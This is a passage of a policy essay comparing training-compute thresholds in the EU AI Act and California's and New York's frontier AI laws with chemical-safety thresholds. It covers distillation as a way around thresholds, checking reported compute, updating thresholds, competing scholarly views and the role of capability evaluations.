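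New York's lawmakers tried to close this gap. An earlier State Senate bill covered any model made by distilling a frontier model. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered only distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition does not mention distillation.

Curl warns that developers could bypass California's law by training a large teacher model and releasing only a student model trained on its answers. This is partly right. A company that trained the teacher itself would still be a frontier developer and, if large enough, would have to assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the law might not require a transparency report for the student, the model the public would use. A developer that trained its student on answers from somebody else's model could be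 outside the law entirely.

A developer can also improve a model's results by using more computation after training, for example by letting it work longer on each question. None of the three laws counts this extra computation towards its training-compute threshold. To account for it, a law would need something closer to Seveso's approach, which sets different quantities for the same flammable liquid depending on the temperature and pressure at which a site keeps it.

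Avoidance is a more serious problem for AI than for chemicals. A company that gets below a chlorine threshold has usually reduced the size of its worst possible accident, but a developer that uses distillation to get below a compute threshold may have a model that is as dangerous as one above it and cheaper to run.

### Checking the figures

An inspector can check a chlorine stock by weighing the cylinders. For training compute, the Commission relies first on the provider's own estimate, which has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵. The margin matters little for a model far from the threshold, but it makes the estimate unreliable in close cases.

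Outsiders know much less, because most leading developers do not publish the training compute of their closed models. Independent estimates therefore depend on guesses about hardware, training time and model size. Alibaba also did not disclose the figure for Qwen, an open model, and Curl notes that regulators and the companies that build on such a model may not know whether it is above the threshold.

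Regulators could check the training compute a developer reports against its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about 234 days, which is much harder to hide than a few extra drums in a warehouse. Regulators would also have far fewer developers to check at this scale than chemical sites. The Commission can evaluate models itself. Under the draft rules described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, it would have to specify the technical means and conditions when it requests access to a model. An evaluation would help it check what a model can do, but not necessarily how much compute its training used.

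### Keeping the thresholds up to date

The Commission must change the European threshold when needed to reflect the state of the art, and can do this without a new act of Parliament. This is a clear advantage over Seveso, where even excluding a harmless substance under Article 4 requires legislation. However, the figure was still 10²⁵ in the official text of July 2026.

California chose a slower procedure. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered. The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) records that lawmakers replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency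 in Frontier AI Act* invited comments until the end of May 2026. The department must favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

EPA has not updated its threshold for methyl isocyanate since 1994, despite newer toxicity data. A training-compute threshold for AI models could be badly out of date after only two or three years without an update.

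### A first filter, or the wrong measure?

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that compute is the best available first filter because it is related to capability, fairly easy to measure, and known before a developer releases a model. They think it should be used to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer has to take.

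Sara Hooker is much less favourable to compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She would replace fixed thresholds with ones that are adjusted as the field changes, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

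Their disagreement depends partly on which duties the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to notify a regulator or publish a short report, wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden, and a crude filter is good enough. Expensive precautions are harder to justify on compute alone. But Hooker's criticism also applies to the models a filter misses, and lighter duties do not help with those. California's legislature acknowledged this problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. Its law has no counterpart to the general duty clause, which applies to dangerous chemicals in any quantity. The EU has a partial substitute in its power to designate a model, but the extra duties begin only when the Commission has told the provider of its decision.

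*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models instead of individual models. A company's security, testing and internal use of AI affect all its models, and a company cannot escape such a rule by distilling one of them. Research on chemical accidents offers some indirect support, since Kleindorfer and colleagues found that a parent company's finances were related to accidents even at sites with similar hazards. But the rule could miss a small company with one dangerous model.

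California and New York now combine the two approaches. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but the amendment replaced this with the revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Revenue is easier to check, but it has less to do with danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still have only the lighter duties. The income test for propane retailers has the same flaw. Spending on compute would better identify the developers that can afford the heavier duties and are most likely to need them.

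### What evaluations could add

An evaluation tests what a finished model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or give useful advice on making a pathogen. It could work much like EPA's worst-case calculation, which lets a remote process above the threshold quantity qualify for lighter duties. The EU already allows something similar when a provider uses test results to rebut the presumption. Evaluations could also identify dangerous models below the compute threshold. EPA's calculation cannot do this for chemicals because companies perform it only for processes above the threshold quantity.

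Evaluations are not yet as uniform as EPA's calculation. Two teams that test the same AI model can get different results depending on how they word the questions, which tools they give the model and how long they let it work. A poor result may mean only that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. The Commission has acknowledged that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. California leaves even more to the company, because large developers define their own capability thresholds and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

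A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, while most evaluations need at least a partly trained model. It would be circular to require every developer to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests to find out whether the law applies to them. A more practical arrangement would use compute to decide who must test, and the results to decide what precautions they must take. Regulators would also need a short, inexpensive set of tests for distilled models and others just below the threshold, where compute is least informative.
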